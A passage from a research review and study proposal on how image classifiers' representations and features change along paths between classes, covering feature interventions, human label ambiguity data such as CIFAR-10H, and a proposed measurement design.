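A feature can change all along a path without affecting the label, and this may be true of the ears that grew in the Pug-to-Chihuahua sequence. For example, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on images of cats and dogs with coloured patches, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when they randomised the colours. On a path from a typical cat in that dataset to a typical dog, the ears, muzzle and patch would all change, but the label would depend almost entirely on the patch.

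A direct test is to hold one feature at its starting value, repeat the path with everything else changing as before, and see whether the crossing point moves. In the last layer, the crossing-point formula gives the answer without running the network. If feature i contributes cᵢ to the change in the gap, the new crossing point is

t* = g(0) / (g(0) − g(1) + cᵢ).

With the four features above, the original crossing is at 0.6. Holding the muzzle fixed moves it to 6/7 ≈ 0.86, and holding the fur fixed moves it to 0.75. Holding the sofa fixed moves it earlier, to 0.55, because the sofa was delaying the change. If the ears stay pointed, the formula gives 1.5, which is beyond the end of the path, so the label never changes.

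The test is more informative in an earlier layer, because it includes how the remaining layers respond to the missing change.

The opposite test changes one feature and keeps everything else at its starting value. It shows whether changing that feature is enough to change the label, while holding the feature still shows whether the change of label requires it. The experiments with StylEx and Flovik's church feature are closer to the opposite test. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines similar ideas for sets of features. A contrastive explanation is a set whose change is enough to alter the prediction, and an abductive explanation is a set that guarantees the prediction as long as it stays unchanged. Both must be minimal, meaning no feature is superfluous. One picture can have several such sets, so there may be no single answer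 to which features caused the change.

### Backup features and compensation

Suppose a network classifies an animal as a dog if it detects either floppy ears or a long muzzle, with g = 1 − 2·max(x₁, x₂). Both features rise from 0 to 1 along the path, and the label changes at 0.5. If either feature is held at 0, the label still changes at 0.5, because the other feature is enough. Each feature therefore seems irrelevant when tested alone, but holding both at 0 prevents the change. If the network instead requires both features, with g = 1 − 2·min(x₁, x₂), holding either one at 0 prevents the change, so each seems to be the sole cause when tested alone.

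Flovik found a case similar to that of the first network. One feature responded to towers in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, probably because other features, such as steeples and stained glass, also identify churches.

Features that usually occur together can also favor different classes when only one of them changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that relies on two correlated cues. When one cue changes, the other still favors the original class, and the label changes only about half the time. A feature with a real effect could therefore fail the test in about half the pictures. Holding pairs or small groups of features fixed would expose such dependencies, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 1,000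 features already form 499,500 pairs.

Later layers can also compensate for the intervention. Suppose a layer rescales each vector to length 1. It turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), but if the first feature is held at 0, it turns (0, 4) into (0, 1). This makes the second feature 25% stronger, even though the intervention didn't change it directly. Some researchers suspect that error correction causes activation plateaus in language models, and such correction could also partly undo the intervention.

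Correlations between features also make it unclear what it means to hold one feature fixed. In photographs of faces, grey hair and old age usually appear together. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a causal model of such concepts to generate several pictures consistent with changing a person from young to old, then calculates the probability that the classifier's label changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) likewise switches concepts on or off while preserving their correlations. These methods measure the effect of a feature together with whatever normally accompanies it. Holding a single activation fixed measures its separate effect, but may create a combination that no photograph produces, such as a cat's ears on a dog.

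The crossing point might then move because the later layers receive an unfamiliar vector. As a control, one could hold fixed other features that change by a similar amount but should have little effect on the gap. If the crossing point moves just as far, the shift is little evidence that the ears matter.

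## What existing studies leave unmeasured, and why

Few studies of the transition between classes include controls of this kind or measure more than a few layers. *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images* (Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues, 2018) covers every layer, but only at the midpoint of a path, because it uses even pixel blends of two photographs. The researchers gave these blends to VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier, and compared each layer's response to the blend with its responses to the two originals. When the network recognised only one of the photographs, the blend's activations were already slightly closer to that photograph's in the first layers, and the difference grew sharply in the last three.

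The table compares this study with the main ones described so far:

| Study | Path | Observed | Model | Between classes? | Comparisons or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefzadeh | straight line in pixels | last hidden layer | 20-layer ResNet | no | small edit to one picture |
| *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* | straight line in wavelet coefficients | output | 12-layer fully connected network | yes | same-class lines |
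| Fisher and colleagues | pixel blends | last hidden layer | wide ResNet, vision transformer | yes | training with and without mixup |
| Gruber and colleagues | pixel blends, midpoint only | all layers | VGG19 | yes | people |
| Black and colleagues | arc within a hidden layer | switching units, labels | InceptionV1 | yes | same-class pairs and untrained network, at path ends only |
| Tětková and colleagues | straight line within each layer | labels | data2vec | no | before and after fine-tuning |
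| Janiak and colleagues | straight line between two prompts' activations | last layer | language models | no image classes | similar prompts, random weights |
| Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal | generated pictures | several hidden layers | small networks | yes | same-class paths, untrained networks |
| *Linking in Style* | last-layer activations, decoded | probabilities, visible parts | ResNet-50 | yes | none |
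| *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* | learned representation, decoded | pictures | generator trained without labels | some | same-class paths |
| Hu and colleagues | pictures from mixed text | probabilities | eight ImageNet classifiers | yes | people |

### What is missing

No study in the table follows a whole path between two classes through every layer of a large image classifier. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal come closest. They followed series of digits through all three hidden layers of one network, but for cats and dogs they plotted only the last convolutional layer of each of three blocks and the pooling layer after them. Papers from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to follow a whole path through every layer either.

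The same-class series had as many pictures as the cat-to-dog series, but paths with the same number of steps can differ in length. Suppose a cat and a dog are 20 apart in pixel space and two cats are 12 apart. If each path is divided into ten equal steps, a step covers 2.0 on the cat-dog path and 1.2 on the cat-cat path. The representation will tend to change more per step on the cat-dog path even if the network has learned nothing about classes. A fair baseline needs same-class pairs that are as far apart as the pairs from different classes.

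Measurements inside networks also mostly use similar classes, such as the digits 4 and 9. Yue and colleagues ordered their transitions from pairs of similar classes to pairs of very different ones, and *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* includes a transition between a bottle and a dog, but both papers show only the generated pictures. Hu and colleagues tested classifiers on an elephant–rabbit series as well as a duck–rabbit series, but measured only the classifiers' outputs.

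The listed studies of vision transformers cover only the last layer, the output, or paths within one class. None of the listed studies tracks a named internal feature, such as one that responds to pointed ears, along a path from one class to another. *Linking in Style* measured the ears in the pictures, which doesn't show how the network responded to them. Research on transformers and internal features is growing quickly, so these two gaps may be smaller than the table suggests.

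### Why these measurements are difficult

Researchers have to choose a path between classes, and there is no natural choice. Even along a fixed path, how far a layer's activations move between neighbouring pictures depends on how the pictures are spaced. Dividing that distance by the distance the pixels move corrects for the spacing. If the activations move 6 units while the pixels move 2, the ratio is 3. Halving the step gives about 3 and 1, so the ratio is still about 3. But the ratio depends on the path, so a result from one kind of path is weak evidence about the network in general.

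Choosing the intermediate images is also difficult, because pixel blends are off-distribution and generated images may reflect the generator's biases. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) studied pixel blends partly because the mixing proportion is known exactly, which is harder to achieve with a generator.

Distances in different layers have no common scale. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but the representation in the earlier layer moves ten times as fast along the path. Dividing the speed at each point by the layer's average speed along the path removes this factor. A value of 3 then means that the representation is moving at three times its average speed in that layer.

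Averaging over many pairs of images can hide a jump. Suppose the representation covers the whole distance from cat to dog in just 2% of each path, moving at 50 times its average speed. If the jump is equally likely to come anywhere from 30% to 70% of the way along, the speed averaged across paths peaks at only about 2.5 times the average, spread over 40% of the path. Aligning the paths at their crossing points before averaging, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did, restores the jump.

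Alignment can also exaggerate a peak. Suppose the logit gap makes 80% of its change within 20% of the path, for reasons unrelated to the classes. A threshold placed at random between the starting and final values has an 80% chance of falling in this fast section. The expected speed at the threshold is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 3.25 times the path's average speed, so change would seem to be concentrated even around a meaningless threshold. The effect should be strongest in the last layers, which determine the logit gap most directly, so it could contribute to the taller peaks that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found in deeper layers. It can't explain their whole result, because the peak in their unaveraged 4-to-9 series appeared only after training.

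### Where people see the change

Standard datasets give every picture exactly one label, even when the picture is ambiguous. If a network's output is split between classes, the label doesn't show whether the network is making a mistake or the picture is unclear to people too.

To measure this ambiguity, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. Each person chose one class per image, and each image received about 51 answers. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, an image's label is the share of answers each class received, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog".

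Few natural photographs lie near the boundaries people draw between classes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses CIFAR-10H to score how uncertain each image's label is, and more than 80% of the images score below 0.1. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree more, so even fewer sharper photographs would probably be ambiguous.

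Ordinary networks reproduce these disagreements poorly, but training on human labels helps. For a VGG network, the cross-entropy between its probabilities and people's answers was 0.71 after ordinary training. Fine-tuning with ordinary labels reduced it to 0.54, mixup to 0.47 and human labels to 0.34. Yousefzadeh reports that most of the images his method marks as ambiguous in the last hidden layer had also been ambiguous to people in earlier experiments, but he gives no figure. These results are for single photographs, so they don't show where a label changes along a path.

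Collins and colleagues did test people on paths, using pixel blends of CIFAR-10 images. They told 81 people which two classes each blend contained and asked them to estimate the proportions. The median estimates changed slowly near the ends of the path and faster around the middle, with a crossing near 50%. Individual blends could differ greatly from this pattern, and people judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. Average confidence fell from 0.79 when one image made up only 10% of the blend to 0.63 for even blends.

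In a smaller test, eight people could divide their probability among all ten classes, and they sometimes gave part of it to a class that wasn't in the blend. So human judgments can also include a third class, at least for pictures this unnatural.

Collins and colleagues also trained networks on the human estimates. When the labels were the average estimates, the networks' probabilities matched CIFAR-10H less closely than when they were standard mixup labels (cross-entropy 1.78 versus 1.65). When the labels also reflected people's stated uncertainty, the match improved to 1.48. The experiment measured the overall match but not where along a blend the networks' labels changed.

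At the midpoint between two photographs, people and networks often recognise the same one. In the experiment by Gruber and colleagues, 300 people saw even blends for a tenth of a second and typed what they had seen. They named only one of the two photographs in 70.5% of trials, and VGG19 recognised only one in 76.5%. When the people and VGG19 each recognised only one, it was the same one 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

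People and the network usually chose the photograph with more or stronger edges. This rule alone predicted 74% of people's choices and 77% of the network's. On a pixel path from a soft-edged cat to a sharp-edged dog, the label should therefore tend to change before the midpoint. Some of the variation in where the label changes probably comes from differences in the photographs' edges rather than from how a network represents the classes.

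Whether 79% is a close match depends on how often people agree with one another. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compares people's classification decisions with those of ten networks. Every network resembled people less than people resembled each other, no matter how briefly people saw the pictures.

A network's uncertainty can match people's much less closely on pictures made to lie on the network's boundary. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about such generated digits. The correlation between a VGG network's uncertainty and people's was 0.08 before fine-tuning on these answers and 0.74 after. The initial correlation may be low partly because of how the pictures were selected, since a correlation tends to be weak when all the examples are ambiguous.

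Boundaries also seem to differ from person to person. Networks fine-tuned on one person's answers predicted that person's answers about 5% more accurately than networks fine-tuned on the whole group. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) proposes the same for facial expressions, based on 22,450 answers from 66 people. If each person switches sharply but at a different point, the average over people will look gradual, as does an average over image pairs with different crossing points.

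Training on human answers brings a network's uncertainty closer to people's, but these studies don't show whether it also moves the point where the network switches class to where people see the change. Hu and colleagues directly compared where networks and people switch, but only for ordinary classifiers, most of which switched earlier than people did.

### A proposed study

One study could address most of these gaps. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are suggestions.

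The researchers would choose six pairs of ImageNet classes, ranging from easily confused to unrelated: beagle and English foxhound, soup bowl and plate, tabby cat and pug, drake and wood rabbit, church and golf ball, and Chihuahua and wine bottle. For each class pair, they would use 100 pairs of photographs with one from each class, and 100 same-class pairs with matching pixel distances. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so many photographs would appear in several pairs. The researchers should therefore compute error bars by resampling photographs rather than pairs.

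Each pair of photographs would get three kinds of path:

- a straight line in pixel space
- an arc within a hidden layer, repeated at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the network's depth
- a straight line between two codes of an image generator such as StyleGAN-XL.

All the paths would start and end at the generator's reconstructions of the two photographs, so only the route would differ. Re-encoding these reconstructions would show how far their features differ from those of the original photographs. The researchers would drop any pair whose reconstructions have the wrong label.

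The main networks would be a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, both trained without mixup. Each would have three untrained copies with random weights. Each would also have another copy trained on the same photographs, but with the two classes of each pair, such as "beagle" and "English foxhound", merged under one label. No class appears in two pairs, so one merged copy per architecture is enough.

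Cacioli distinguishes between stretching that comes from learning categories and stretching that comes from the format of the input, and the merged copy helps tell them apart. A peak that appears because the pictures change abruptly should also appear in the merged copy, while one that appears because the network has learned to separate the two classes should shrink there.

The measurement has four steps:

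1. Divide each path into 100 equal steps and record the logits and the output of every block of layers at all 101 points.
2. Calculate the representation speed in each block and divide it by the pixel speed at the same point. For a path within a hidden layer, divide by the speed in that layer instead. Then divide by the average of this ratio along the path.
3. Find neighbouring points with different labels, locate the crossing between them by repeated halving, and align the paths there.
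4. Divide the average speed within 5% of the path on either side of the crossing by the average speed elsewhere.

If the relative speed averages 3 near the crossing, it must average about 0.78 elsewhere, which gives a peak ratio of 3.9. The researchers would use the trained network's crossing point for the untrained and merged copies.

Same-class paths usually don't cross a decision boundary, so they need another point of alignment. The researchers could align all the paths at the point where the last layer's activation vector is equally far from its values at the two ends, then repeat the comparison. A peak caused only by alignment should then appear on both same-class and cross-class paths.

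The study should keep paths that pass through a third class or cross the boundary several times as a separate group, aligned at the point where each path first leaves the starting class. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal excluded paths through a third class, which are the most direct evidence for the detour account. For every path, the researchers would also measure the distance in the last hidden layer between each point and its nearest training image.

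To follow named features, researchers would train sparse autoencoders on a middle block and on the last block. For the 20 features that contribute most to the change in the logit gap, they would record where along the path each feature completes half of its change. If an ear feature reaches that point 0.35 of the way along the path and the label changes at 0.5, the ear feature changes earlier than the label.

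People would judge some of the same generated pictures. Ten generator paths per class pair, with 11 pictures per path, would give 660 pictures. If 180 people each judged the pictures from ten paths in random order, each picture would get 30 answers. People would assign probabilities to several classes instead of choosing one, and the researchers would estimate each person's crossing point separately before averaging.

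The computation is modest. With 1,200 pairs of photographs and five paths per pair (including the three hidden-layer versions), each network would process about 600,000 inputs. Training the merged copies would probably take longer than all the measurements.

### What each account predicts

The three accounts of the transition lead to different expectations:

| Measurement | Threshold account | Stretching account | Detour account |
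|---|---|---|---|
| Speed near the crossing | same as on same-class paths | higher than on same-class paths | possibly two peaks, on entering and leaving the middle region |
| Labels along the path | one change, no third class | one change, no third class | often a third class, unless the middle region is only off-distribution |
| Distance to the nearest training image | no clear prediction | large only briefly, near the crossing | large over a long section |
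| Effect of merging the labels | little change in speed | peak shrinks or disappears | middle region shrinks |
| Named features | change at scattered points | change together near the crossing | some appear only in the middle |

Different accounts of how the representation changes may fit different layers. Existing results for cats and dogs suggest that the rate of change along the path is steady in the first blocks and has a peak in the last ones. There may also be more detours between distant classes, such as a Chihuahua and a bottle, than between similar ones, such as two breeds of hound.

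The stretching account would be best supported if cross-class paths had higher peaks than matched same-class paths for all three kinds of path, and if merging the labels reduced the difference. A peak only on hidden-layer paths would suggest that unfamiliar mixtures cause it, and a peak only on generated pictures would suggest that the generator does.

The merged copy is the control most likely to produce an unclear result. ImageNet has more than a hundred other dog breeds, and telling them apart may require the same features that separate beagles from foxhounds. The peak could therefore remain after the merging even if category learning had caused it. The result for the church and golf ball pair would be easier to interpret because ImageNet has fewer classes similar to either one.
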